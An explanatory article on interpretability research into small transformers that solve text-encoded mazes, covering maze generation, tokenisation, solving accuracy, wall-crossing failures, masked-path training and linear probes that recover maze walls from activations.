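# How transformers trained on mazes represent which cells are connected

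## What does a maze look like to a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies today's large language models. It reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next one. In a language model the tokens are mostly pieces of words, but they can represent other things, and since 2023 researchers have trained small transformers on mazes. The model receives the maze, a start and a goal as text, never as a picture, and writes out a path one cell at a time. Some of these models still find their way to the goal, which raises the question of whether they build something like a map internally. This is at least feasible to investigate, because the models are small and every maze has a known solution.

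### Three ways to make a maze

The mazes in most of this research are square grids of cells. Two neighbouring cells have either an open passage between them, called a connection, or a wall. Such a maze is a graph, with cells as nodes and connections as edges. Making a maze means choosing which pairs of neighbours to connect. An n × n grid has 2n(n−1) such pairs, so a 3×3 grid has 12 and a 6×6 grid has 60.

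Many of the studies take their mazes from maze-dataset, an open-source Python library. Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, built it partly so that researchers could test models on mazes unlike the ones in training, which requires close control over how each maze comes about. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), in *maze-dataset*, a later paper on the same library, use a 3×3 maze to explain how the software stores its data. Drawn as a graph, with row and column numbers that start from zero in the top left corner, that maze looks like this:

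```
(0,0) --- (0,1)     (0,2)
  |         |         |
(1,0)     (1,1) --- (1,2)
                      |
(2,0) --- (2,1) --- (2,2)
```

The maze has eight connections and four walls. The connections form a spanning tree, which means they link every cell without creating loops, so exactly one path runs between any two cells.

The library usually generates spanning trees by randomized depth-first search, as described on the documentation page maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.generation.generators*. The search starts at a random cell and marks it as visited. It then repeatedly picks a random unvisited neighbour, removes the wall in between and moves there. When it reaches a cell with no unvisited neighbours, it goes back to the most recent cell that still has one and continues from there. The maze above could have come from a search that started at (1,0), went up to (0,0), right to (0,1), down to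 (1,1), right to (1,2), down to (2,2) and then left along the bottom row to (2,0). Since (2,0) has no unvisited neighbours, the search would then go back to (1,2) and remove the wall between it and (0,2), the last unvisited cell.

Every new passage leads to an unvisited cell, so no passage can close a loop. The search also extends each path until it reaches a cell with no unvisited neighbours, which produces long, winding corridors. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (Ivanitskiy, Spies, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) shows a 6×6 example in which the route from (0,0) to (3,2) passes through 24 of the 36 cells. Without walls, those two cells would be five steps apart.

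With the "forkless" setting, the software doesn't keep earlier cells to return to, so generation ends at the first dead end. The maze is a single corridor in which no cell has more than two connections, and the rest of the grid is cut off. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained one of their models on mazes like this in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023). The solver's only real decision is which way to leave the starting cell. After that, it just has to follow the corridor and recognise the goal.

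Pure percolation opens each possible connection independently with some probability p, which can leave some cells stranded and put others on loops. For their interpretability work, Ivanitskiy and colleagues combined it with depth-first search, building a spanning tree and then opening each remaining wall with probability 0.1. A spanning tree on a 6×6 grid leaves 25 walls, so this adds two or three connections on average. Each one closes a loop, since the tree already had a route between its two ends, so the maze may have more than one shortest path. The library finds its solutions with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and its implementation doesn't favor any route over another of equal length. This makes marking a model's path less clear-cut than on a spanning tree, where any path that differs from the stored one is either wrong or doubles back on itself.

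### The maze as a string of tokens

To train a transformer, the library turns the maze, the start, the goal and the solution into one line of text. With (1,0) as the start, or "origin", and (2,0) as the goal, or "target", the 3×3 maze comes out like this:

```
adjacency list   (1,2) <--> (0,2) ;  (2,0) <--> (2,1) ;
                 (0,0) <--> (0,1) ;  (2,2) <--> (1,2) ;
                 (1,1) <--> (0,1) ;  (1,0) <--> (0,0) ;
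                 (2,1) <--> (2,2) ;  (1,2) <--> (1,1) ;
origin           (1,0)
target           (2,0)
path             (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0)
```

The labels on the left are for human readers. In the real sequence, each part sits between an opening and a closing marker token. A whole coordinate pair such as (1,2) is a single token, and so are the double arrow and the semicolon. The origin and target here are neighbours on the grid, but a wall separates them, and the only route passes through eight of the nine cells.

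Depth-first search begins with one visited cell and adds exactly one connection for each further cell, so a spanning tree on n² cells has n²−1 connections. Each connection takes four tokens (a cell, the arrow, another cell and a semicolon), so the adjacency list is 4(n²−1) tokens long. That is 32 tokens for a 3×3 maze, 96 for 5×5, 140 for 6×6 and 192 for 7×7. With the markers, the origin, the target and the eight cells of the path, the complete 3×3 example has 50 tokens. Forkless mazes usually have shorter lists because the corridor rarely covers the grid. Percolation makes the list longer, about 150 tokens on average for a 6×6 maze at p = 0.1.

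The semicolons also appear at every fourth position. If the marker that opens the list is at position 0, they are at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on, up to 140 in a 6×6 maze. This regularity makes the model easier to study, and Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) use it extensively in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*.

The 2025 version of the library has 19 settings for how to write a maze, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues count more than 5.8 million possible combinations. They offer so many because transformers can be quite sensitive to the exact form of their input.

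### What the text leaves out

A person reading the list above can tell from the coordinates that (1,0) and (2,0) are neighbours, but the model has no access to those numbers. It receives each token as an entry in a vocabulary, equivalent to a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Any two such vectors are at right angles, so before training (1,0) is as far from (2,0) as it is from a cell on the opposite side of the grid. Replacing the cell names with arbitrary words throughout the data would not change the model's task. An n×n grid has n² cell tokens and n⁴ ordered pairs, or 1,296 pairs on a 6×6 grid, and the model has to learn from examples how the two cells in each pair relate.

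A transformer can learn the layout of the grid from which tokens occur together over millions of mazes, because connections only join neighbouring cells and consecutive cells in a correct path are also neighbours. The layout is the same in every maze, so training can store it in the network's weights. But the passages between neighbours change from maze to maze, and for a maze that was not in the training data, the model can only get them from the list of connections in its input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that exact duplicates hardly ever turn up, even in large datasets, so memory of earlier mazes is not much of a substitute for using the list.

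The overall shape of the maze is hard to see from the list. The library shuffles the connections by default, and either cell of a pair may come first. The eight connections in the 3×3 maze above can be listed in 8! orders, and each connection can be written two ways, so more than ten million different adjacency lists describe the same maze. Two connections that share a cell may be next to each other in the text or a hundred tokens apart.

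The list does not include walls. A solver can tell that there is a wall between (1,0) and (2,0) only by checking the whole list and finding that none of the eight connections joins those two cells. So if researchers find that a model's internal state at one point records where all the walls are, they can be fairly confident that the model put the record together itself. This is the main reason the format suits the question. The library can also render its mazes as grids of pixels for other kinds of network, but finding such a record would be much less informative there because the input already shows the geometry and the walls.

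Another text format lists the obstacles directly. A wall is a blocked cell instead of a missing passage, and the generator blocks a random 30 to 50 percent of the grid. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) used this format for transformers that learn from logs of A* search. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024) compares the two formats on 3×3 mazes. In the blocked-cell version, the prompt consists of "start 0 2", "goal 1 0", "wall 1 2" and "wall 2 0", plus a token at each end, for a total of 14 tokens. Each number is a separate token, so cells in the same row or column share a token, and the vocabulary itself encodes part of the grid's geometry. Nolte and colleagues suspect that this makes learning easier, though sequences are longer for the same number of cells.

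The two formats also differ in what a solver must infer. In the blocked-cell format, the prompt lists the blocked cells, and the solver must infer that two neighboring cells are connected because neither is on the list. A record of the walls inside a model trained on this format would be weaker evidence of a map, since it might be little more than a copy of the prompt. Blocked-cell mazes also usually have many routes between start and goal, often with several tied for shortest.

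### Inside the transformer

The models in these studies learn mostly by next-token prediction. For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training adjusts the network's weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

P is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given all the tokens before it. The loss for that token is zero when P is 1 and grows without limit as P approaches zero. In the worked maze, most path tokens are easy to predict for a model that has the connections right, because there is only one way forward. The exception is the step after (1,2), where the path could legally go up to (0,2) or down to (2,2), but only one of these leads to the target.

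After training, researchers test the model with a rollout. They give it everything up to and including the marker that opens the path, add the token with the highest probability to the sequence, and run the model again, repeating this until it produces the marker that closes the path. Nothing in this procedure prevents the model from writing (1,0) and then (2,0), despite the wall between them, so it has to learn to avoid crossing walls during training.

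A transformer represents its input as a set of vectors, one for each position in the sequence. The embedding layer first replaces each token with a learned vector, which is 512 numbers long in the models of Spies and colleagues. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, six in their models. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at each position is a running total of the embedding and all the updates so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and it is usually where they look for a map of the maze. At the end, the model compares the final vector with every token in the vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities.

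Each layer has two parts. One is a small feed-forward network, often called an MLP, which works on each position separately. The other is a group of attention heads, and these are the only components that move information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector q and a key vector k for every position. The attention that position i pays to position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

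weight(i, j) ∝ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the weights for each position i sum to 1. The head then takes information from the positions in proportion to their weights, passes it through a learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. In these models j can never be later than i. Information flows only forwards, so a token in the middle of the adjacency list can carry nothing about the connections still to come. Only positions at the end of the list or after it can reflect the whole maze.

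Matching queries and keys does not by itself account for a token's position. Although the connections can be listed in any order, the order of tokens within a connection matters a great deal. Without position information, a model might detect that (1,2) occurs three times in the list but have little to help it identify the three cells paired with it. Positional encodings supply this information, and the maze studies use two kinds.

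A learned positional encoding is a table with one trainable vector for every position. The model adds this vector to the token embedding before the first layer, so the residual stream carries both position and content. Spies and colleagues compare a model that has this table with an otherwise similar one that doesn't. The first has 262,144 more parameters, which is 512 positions times 512 numbers per position. Training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest training sequence, so a maze with enough connections to exceed that length makes the model use untrained vectors.

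A rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, and adds nothing to the residual stream. The dot product of a query and a key depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so position affects it only through the distance between the two tokens. Being three tokens back therefore has the same effect at position 8 as at position 140. This seems well suited to a list that repeats the same four-token pattern throughout.

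### Where the work began

The maze transformers came out of AI Safety Camp, a programme that organises team research on risks from AI. Michael Ivanitskiy, then a doctoral student in applied mathematics, led one of its 2023 projects. A participant's page, *Maze Solving Transformer Models*, dates the cohort to March through June of that year. Ivanitskiy had earlier worked at the AI company Conjecture, trying to find search inside a fairly large transformer trained on human chess games, but that project proved too ambitious. Ivanitskiy's proposal, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, was to look for search using a toy problem with known solutions and unlimited data.

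The team defined search as a process inside the network that considers possible future steps before choosing the next one. A rule of thumb that happens to work on familiar mazes would not count, although the team accepted that the line between the two is blurred. They were interested in search because they were concerned about mesa-optimizers, trained systems that perform their own optimization, possibly towards a goal other than the one they were trained for.

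The proposal contains a neat argument specific to mazes. If there are two plausible ways to leave the origin and the model reliably picks the right one, it must in some sense have solved the maze before it writes its first step. This is persuasive when the origin is at a fork. In the 3×3 example, though, the first four steps from (1,0) are forced, and the model has no choice to make until (1,2). The argument applies at that fork instead, after the model has had several more tokens to compute with. A model could also guess right more often than chance by heading roughly towards the target, so the argument depends heavily on how reliably the model picks the right path.

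*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* set out hypotheses before the team published its results, and invited readers to make predictions. Two of the hypotheses concern how the model works out where it can move. "Lattice-adjacency heads" would be attention heads that, at a given cell, attend to the tokens of its neighbours on the grid, whether or not a wall separates them. An "adjacency circuit" would then find the actual connections by locating each place where the current cell occurs in the adjacency list and picking out the cell on the other side of the arrow. The team expected this to take at least two layers of attention. That makes sense, because an occurrence of (1,2) in the list does not contain its partner, so one head has to bring the two together before another can use the pair.

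Other hypotheses concerned how the model chooses a route. It might discard dead ends early on, as some image-based maze networks appear to do, or extend several candidate paths in parallel and keep the shortest. It might give extra weight to bottleneck cells, or explicitly represent the target. The team also expected the residual stream to contain some information about the future path, and proposed to test this by training a simple classifier for each cell to predict whether the path would pass through it. The number of layers limits all of these methods. The route in their 6×6 example is 23 steps long, so a six-layer network cannot work it out in one pass at one step per layer. It would have to treat whole stretches of corridor as single units or find some other shortcut.

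The team did not expect to find a textbook algorithm. They thought any search the models learned would run over shortcuts of this kind rather than cell by cell, and they considered it fairly plausible that the models would learn no systematic search.

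## How well do these models solve mazes, and how do they fail?

Most of the work on the internals of maze transformers concerns four models. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained the first two, hallway and jirpy, in 2023. Hallway, the smaller one, was trained only on mazes without forks, and it learned to predict every token, including the shuffled adjacency list. Jirpy, the larger one, was trained on mazes with many forks to predict only the path tokens. Spies and colleagues later trained a large batch of models with different settings. They picked the best model for each type of positional encoding, Stan (learned) and Terry (rotary).

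| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Training mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hallway | about 1.2 million | 6 | 128 | 3 million, forkless |
| jirpy | about 9.6 million | 12 | 256 | 5 million, forking, various sizes |
| Stan | 19.2 million | 6 | 512 | full 5×5 and sparse 6×6 |
| Terry | 19.0 million | 6 | 512 | full 5×5 and sparse 6×6 |

An appendix table in the 2023 paper swaps the parameter counts of hallway and jirpy. A rough calculation confirms the counts in the main text. Excluding embeddings, a transformer of this design has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, or 1.2 million for hallway and 9.4 million for jirpy.

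Stan solves 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. The best comparable figure for jirpy is 82.4%, measured on full 6×6 mazes. These have longer adjacency lists than the mazes Stan and Terry trained on, so the gap is weak evidence of which model is better.

### Reaching the goal through the walls

Ivanitskiy and colleagues scored the rollouts of their two models in three ways. A rollout is exactly correct if it matches the stored shortest path. It is valid if it never crosses a wall, even if it doubles back on itself. And it reaches the target if its last cell is the target, no matter how it got there. They ran each model once on 256 mazes of each type, so a difference of a few percentage points could easily be chance. All figures are percentages:

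| Maze type | Model | 6×6 exact | 6×6 valid | 6×6 target | 7×7 exact | 7×7 valid | 7×7 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forkless | hallway | 38.3 | 54.3 | 87.1 | 36.3 | 50.8 | 87.1 |
| Forkless | jirpy | 38.7 | 53.5 | 64.5 | 52.7 | 59.8 | 80.5 |
| Depth-first | hallway | 24.2 | 37.5 | 94.5 | 36.7 | 41.4 | 76.6 |
| Depth-first | jirpy | 82.4 | 84.0 | 99.2 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 98.4 |
| With percolation | hallway | 24.2 | 49.6 | 92.6 | 17.6 | 74.2 | 28.9 |
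| With percolation | jirpy | 70.7 | 87.1 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 26.6 | 98.4 |

On 6×6 depth-first mazes, hallway reaches the target in 94.5% of rollouts but follows a valid path in only 37.5%. At least 57% of its rollouts therefore reach the target by crossing a wall. Typically the path goes wrong, perhaps into a dead end, and the model then writes the target cell and the end-of-path marker.

This suggests that the model learned how a path ends separately from how a path moves. Every path in the training data ends with the target, and the model can learn that rule without using the maze's layout. The training data also contains no examples of recovering from a mistake, because correct paths never enter a dead end and come back out. After a wrong turn, the model is in a situation that training didn't cover, and ending at the target is probably the strongest learned pattern that still applies.

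The figures for jirpy fit this explanation. On the same mazes, 84.0% of its rollouts are valid and 82.4% are exactly correct, so it rarely takes a legal detour. When it fails, it nearly always crosses a wall. Yet given a correct partial path, it predicts the next cell correctly 99.2% of the time (excluding the two ends of the path), and a linear probe can read most of the walls from its activations. A jump through a wall is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the wall. It may represent the wall but fail to use that information once the path has gone wrong.

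With percolation, the exact scores are a lower bound, because other shortest paths count as wrong.

The results on forkless mazes are stranger. Hallway was trained on this type of maze, but it gets the path exactly right in only 38.3% of cases. A program that chose a direction at random at the origin and then followed the corridor would be right at least half the time. Some of hallway's errors are very basic, such as failing to repeat the origin as the first cell of the path (9% of cases) or missing the end of the path (13%). Ivanitskiy and colleagues suspect that hallway does badly because 6×6 mazes give it shorter prompts than those in its training. That may be part of the reason, but hallway does no better on forkless 7×7 mazes. Unfamiliar prompts could also explain why jirpy does much worse on forkless 6×6 mazes than on forking ones, which ought to be harder.

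### The first step

To find out where rollouts go wrong, Ivanitskiy and colleagues also gave the models the correct text up to some point and checked only the next token. Both models always predict the marker that opens the path. On every type of maze, both are least accurate on the first step away from the origin. On 6×6 depth-first mazes, hallway gets this step right 67.2% of the time and jirpy 86.7%.

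This is because the first step usually requires choosing between directions, and most later steps don't. Suppose the origin in the 3×3 maze from the previous section were (1,1). The path could go to (0,1) or (1,2), and only (1,2) leads to the target at (2,0). A path that arrives at (1,1) from (0,1) can only continue to (1,2), because going back is never correct. The first step therefore requires knowing something about where the target is in the maze, while a step along a corridor only requires knowing the current cell, its connections and the previous cell. Later forks also require knowledge of the target, but the test of later steps picks a random point on the path, and most points are in corridors.

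The jirpy model gets the first step wrong in 13.3% of mazes and fails to produce an exactly correct path in 17.6%, so roughly three quarters of its failures may begin at the first step. Its accuracy is also about the same for short and long paths, as expected if the errors happened early rather than building up along the way. However, the same is true of a baseline that follows corridors and picks at random at forks, so path length may be a poor measure of difficulty in these mazes.

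The original project proposal argued that reliably getting the first step right shows that a model has already solved the maze. For jirpy, 86.7% accuracy is fairly good evidence of this, though forced first steps and lucky guesses will have raised the figure. There is little evidence of it for hallway, which gets the first step right only 71.5% of the time even on forkless mazes, where that step is the only decision and guessing would score somewhat above 50%.

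### Longer lists

A full 7×7 maze has 48 connections, compared with 35 for a full 6×6 maze. On depth-first mazes, this increase cuts jirpy's exactly correct rollouts from 82.4% to 29.3%. Jirpy gets the first step right only 60.2% of the time but still reaches the target in 98.4% of cases, so it now jumps through walls much as hallway does. Its training mazes were dense only within 6×6 sections of the grid. Hallway's scores change less because it never trained on dense mazes. On 7×7 mazes with percolation, 74.2% of hallway's rollouts are valid but only 28.9% reach the target, which looks like a mistake. The target figure is higher in every other case, so the two numbers may have been swapped.

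Spies and colleagues designed their training to test this kind of generalization more cleanly. They placed their 5×5 and 6×6 mazes within a 7×7 grid so that the models would see all 49 cell tokens during training. A full 7×7 maze then has more connections but no new tokens. Only their models with rotary positions generalized to such mazes at all. Stan fails on any maze with more connections than it saw in training, presumably because its position table contains untrained vectors. This weakness also spoils some of the later attempts to edit Stan's internal state.

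Rotary position encodings help models generalize to mazes with more cells, but they aren't enough on their own. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained six-layer rotary transformers on spanning-tree mazes within a fixed 8×8 grid and varied how many cells each maze covered. Models that learned only to find shortest paths, or only to write out a depth-first search including the backtracking, generalized poorly to mazes with more cells than they had trained on. But when a model learned both tasks, with mazes of up to 64 cells for one and up to 32 for the other, it also began to succeed at the second task on mazes with more than 32 cells. This happened whichever task had the larger mazes, although the results varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. The transfer was generally weaker without any positional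 encoding.

### Filling gaps in the path

All the models so far learned by next-token prediction. In December 2024, Nolte and colleagues showed that a different training objective, MLM-U, works much better on mazes. It hides random cells of the solution path, and the model has to fill them in from the maze and whatever remains visible. For the 3×3 maze, a training example might look like this:

```
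(1,0)  ?  ?  (1,1)  ?  ?  (2,1)  (2,0)
```

The model can find the first two missing cells by working forwards from (1,0) or backwards from (1,1). For each batch, the software draws a masking rate μ uniformly between 0 and 1 and hides each path token with that probability. At a low rate only a cell or two may be missing. At a high rate the model has to produce nearly the whole route at once. The loss is

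L = −E_μ [ log P(hidden path tokens | maze, visible path tokens) ]

where E_μ is the average over masking rates. The maze, the origin and the target always stay visible.

The network's encoder reads the maze and the visible part of the path, and its decoder fills in the gaps. The decoder starts from the same learned vector at every position, so its own input contains only the position of each gap, and all other information comes from the encoder. In tests, the model still generates its path from left to right, one token at a time, like a model trained on next-token prediction.

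Nolte and colleagues trained on 100,000 mazes of each size and tested on 2,000 new ones. For the blocked-cell mazes, they took the next-token results from Lehnert and colleagues, some of whose models also learned from logs of A* search. The figures are percentages of exactly correct paths:

| Mazes | Training | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | Next token, 8M parameters | 100 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
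| Depth-first | MLM-U, 8M | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |
| Blocked-cell | Next token, 15M | – | 93.6 | – | 39.0 | 13.3 |
| Blocked-cell | Next token, 175M | – | 94.9 | – | 53.5 | 19.3 |
| Blocked-cell | Next token with A* logs, 175M | – | 98.5 | – | 90.4 | 70.2 |
| Blocked-cell | MLM-U, 8M | – | 98.5 | – | 95.2 | 85.5 |

On 30×30 blocked-cell mazes, MLM-U outperforms a model more than twenty times its size that was also trained on search logs. It also needs less data than next-token training. 25,000 mazes are enough for MLM-U to solve 10×10 depth-first mazes perfectly, while next-token training never exceeds about 46%. The next-token model fits its training mazes faster than MLM-U does, but it generalizes poorly to new ones.

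Part of the explanation may be that next-token training makes the task too easy. The model always sees the correct path up to the current cell, so it can predict most tokens by following the corridor, and only the forks train it to plan. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, studied an extreme case in which two paths lead away from a start node and never fork again. Models trained only to predict the next token stay at 50%, which is chance, however much data they get. Models trained to also predict the token after next reach 100%.

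Huang and colleagues worked out why by analysing a simplified two-layer transformer. The extra prediction trains the first layer to attend to the end node, and the second layer then finds the node that leads to it, so the model solves the problem backwards. They saw the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer model. Predicting several tokens also has an advantage beyond removing the shortcut of following the last edge. On trees that fork at every step, where that shortcut doesn't help, next-token models begin to learn, but models that predict several tokens still do better in most settings.

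The comparison by Nolte and colleagues has two weaknesses. First, their MLM-U models have an encoder and a decoder, whereas their next-token models for depth-first mazes have only a decoder, so the models differ in architecture as well as training objective. Architecture is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because next-token training with an encoder and a decoder did worse on 10×10 mazes. Second, they used only 100,000 training mazes, compared with the five million that jirpy trained on, and more data might help a model that overfits.

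Accuracy also depends on which cells are hidden. When Nolte and colleagues hid everything after a random point in the path, so that the model only predicted forwards, it solved fewer than 4% of 10×10 blocked-cell mazes. Numerical precision matters too. With 16-bit positional encodings, the model generally found the right route through large mazes but skipped some cells and repeated others. Switching to 32 bits raised its accuracy on 30×30 depth-first mazes from 40% to 93.8%.

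MLM-U did not help models generalize to larger mazes, where accuracy was zero. A model trained on 20×20 mazes also solved none of the 10×10 mazes when they were presented on their own, but it solved all of them when Nolte and colleagues placed them in the corner of a random 20×20 maze. Evidently it could solve the small mazes, but only in a prompt that looked like its training data.

### Results since 2024

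MLM-U is closely related to masked diffusion, a way of generating text by filling in hidden tokens over several rounds. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) applied it to the same kind of 10×10 depth-first maze, using a 6-million-parameter model. The model was most accurate when it filled in one token per round, but filling in several at once when it was confident kept most of that accuracy with as few as about five rounds.

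*Loopholing All the Way* (Deschenaux, Ilieva and colleagues, 2026) uses 20×20 blocked-cell mazes whose shortest paths have at least 71 cells, with only 1,000 mazes for training. Two diffusion models that pass information from one round to the next solve about 92% of them, and a next-token model solves 9.4%. The next-token result is weak evidence about models like jirpy, because in this format the model has to copy out the whole grid row by row and mark the cells on the path, so it must often decide the middle of a route before it has written the beginning.

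The highest scores now come from recursive models, which repeatedly apply the same small network to their own internal state. Many are tested on Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes that can have a huge number of shortest paths, and the usual scoring accepts only one. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) therefore also counts any shortest path as correct, and by that measure its models solve 94.07% of the mazes. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports a model that matches the stored path in 78.8% of 1,000 mazes. Of its 212 other answers, 191 are still valid paths, so unlike hallway, it rarely breaks the rules of the maze. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) uses 30×30 mazes with a single shortest path of 100 to 140 cells. Its models have 9,000 to 128,000 parameters and score between 98.9% and 99.9%, excluding training runs that failed early. But these models receive the maze as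 a grid, while jirpy, Stan and Terry receive it as a shuffled list.

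## Can the whole maze be read from a single token?

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a finished network. It multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the probe predicts that some property is present, such as a wall between two particular cells. Training changes only the probe's weights. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

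Researchers keep the probe simple because the adjacency list determines every wall, so a powerful enough classifier could work out the whole maze from the raw text. Its success would reveal nothing about the transformer. Alain and Bengio compare a photo of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photo. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so its success suggests that the network has already turned the list into something close to a map.

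This inference needs some care, because even random processing can make a property easier to read. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio probed a network before training it, and its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

### A probe for each side of each cell

Ivanitskiy and colleagues took their method from work on Othello, a board game. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, had used linear probes to read the board from a transformer that predicted moves. For mazes, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer, every cell and each of the four directions. On a 6×6 maze this comes to 144 probes per layer, or 1,728 for the 12 layers of jirpy, the larger of their two models. A probe predicts a wall when

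R_l · p_l(x, y, dir) > 0.5

Here R_l is the residual stream at layer l, and p_l(x, y, dir) is the probe for one side of the cell (x, y). Both are vectors of 256 numbers in jirpy. The threshold is 0.5, halfway between 0 (an open passage) and 1 (a wall). In the 3×3 maze from the first section, the cell (1,0) has an opening above it and walls on its other three sides, one of which is the edge of the grid. So three of its four probes should give values above 0.5.

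All the probes read the residual stream at the same token, the marker that opens the path. This is the last token of the prompt, so attention can bring it information from the entire adjacency list. Because the token is the same in every maze, its vector before the first layer contains no information about the maze except its position in the sequence, which reveals at most the length of the list. Anything a probe can read at this token about individual walls must therefore have arrived through attention.

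### What a probe score means

An accuracy figure for these probes is hard to interpret without a baseline. One can be calculated for a full 6×6 spanning tree, although the paper doesn't do this. Of the 144 cell sides, 24 are on the outer edge and always have a wall. The other 120 are the two sides of each of the 60 possible connections. A spanning tree opens 35 of these connections, so 70 sides are open and 50 have a wall. Guessing "wall" on the outer edge and "open" everywhere else, with no knowledge of the particular maze, would therefore be right for 94 of the 144 sides, or 65%.

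The outer walls also make higher scores look slightly better than they are. If the probes get all of them right, every mistake falls on the 120 inner sides:

| Accuracy on all 144 sides | Mistakes per maze | Accuracy on the 120 inner sides |
|---|---|---|
| 65.3% (constant guess) | 50 | 58.3% |
| 80% | 28.8 | 76% |
| 90% | 14.4 | 88% |
| 95% | 7.2 | 94% |
| 99% | 1.4 | 98.8% |

Ivanitskiy and colleagues note a related effect in their own results, where probes for edge cells score very well because one of each cell's four sides is always a wall, or two at the corners.

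The baseline depends on the type of maze. Percolation at p = 0.1 opens two or three more connections, which raises the baseline to about 69%. In a forkless maze with a corridor of 20 cells, only 38 of the 144 sides are open, so guessing "wall" everywhere is right for 74% of sides. Since jirpy trained on mazes of various sizes and densities, the 65% baseline applies only when the test mazes are full 6×6 spanning trees.

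A score of 70% would be poor evidence of a map in the model, because a probe could also beat the constant guess without one. It might learn that walls are more common in some places than others. Or attention might collect all the cell tokens in the list, so that the vector reflects how often each cell occurs. A cell that occurs once is a dead end, with walls on all sides but one, and a probe could use this even if the model never represented which cells are connected. In depth-first mazes, though, the counts probably don't help much, because most cells are in corridors and occur exactly twice.

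*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes a more general safeguard. A probe's score depends on what the probe can learn by itself as well as on what the activations contain. To separate the two, researchers train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, which it can only learn by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. For mazes, the control task could pair each activation vector with the walls of some other maze. A linear probe with 256 weights has little room to memorise thousands of such pairs, so on new mazes it would probably do roughly as well as the constant guess.

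### A map at layer 2

Ivanitskiy and colleagues averaged the probes' accuracy over all cells and directions in 15,000 mazes. In jirpy, accuracy was highest at layer 2 and declined in later layers. They also trained probes on many other transformers with different settings, and jirpy had both the best probes and the highest maze-solving accuracy. The best sets of probes across all these transformers exceeded 90%, so jirpy's must have too. This is far above what constant guesses can achieve on a full spanning tree, where it would mean fewer than 15 mistakes on 144 sides.

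Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues redrew four random mazes using only the vector at the path marker. They coloured each wall by whether the probes predicted it correctly, omitted it or added it wrongly. They note on their poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, that they did not cherry-pick the examples.

In a spanning tree, omitting a wall creates a loop, and adding one cuts the maze in two because there is no other way around. The two probes on either side of a wall are trained separately, so their predictions can also contradict each other. A nearly perfect reconstruction can therefore still show the wrong route between two cells.

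The rise and fall across layers may seem odd, because a network can't add information about its input as it goes along. For quantities X, Y and Z, where Z depends on X only through Y, the data processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In a transformer, however, this limit applies to all token positions taken together. A single position can gain information as attention brings it in from elsewhere, and this is presumably what happens at the path marker in the first layers.

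The later decline is harder to explain. In the image networks that Alain and Bengio studied, probes kept improving almost all the way to the last layer. But those probes predicted the same labels as the networks, so training made these labels easy to read from the final layers. Jirpy outputs the next token, not the walls, so its final layers may blur or overwrite the wall directions as they single out that token.

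Large language models often show a similar pattern. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list studies of sentiment, political views and truthfulness in which linear probes work best in the middle layers, and call the reason an open problem. The peak in jirpy comes earlier, at layer 2 of 12. An early peak would make sense if the model had to represent the connections before it could compute a route. The tuned lens, a different method for reading intermediate layers, also shows information about neighbouring cells at this stage.

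### Good solvers without a readable map

Other models in the sweep that solved mazes well and had probe accuracy above 90% showed the same early peak, with four fifths peaking at layer 2 and the rest at layer 3. Models that solved mazes badly often had their best probes in later layers, but their probe accuracy never exceeded 80%. Width and training time were the only settings that seemed to correlate with better performance, and the correlations were too weak for strong conclusions.

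Some models solved mazes well even though linear probes could not recover a map at the path marker. The poster summarises this as "Not all transformers form linear world models (but the best ones do)". These models may still have a map. They could keep the connections at the tokens of the adjacency list and look them up when needed, in which case they would have no reason to collect them at the end of the prompt.

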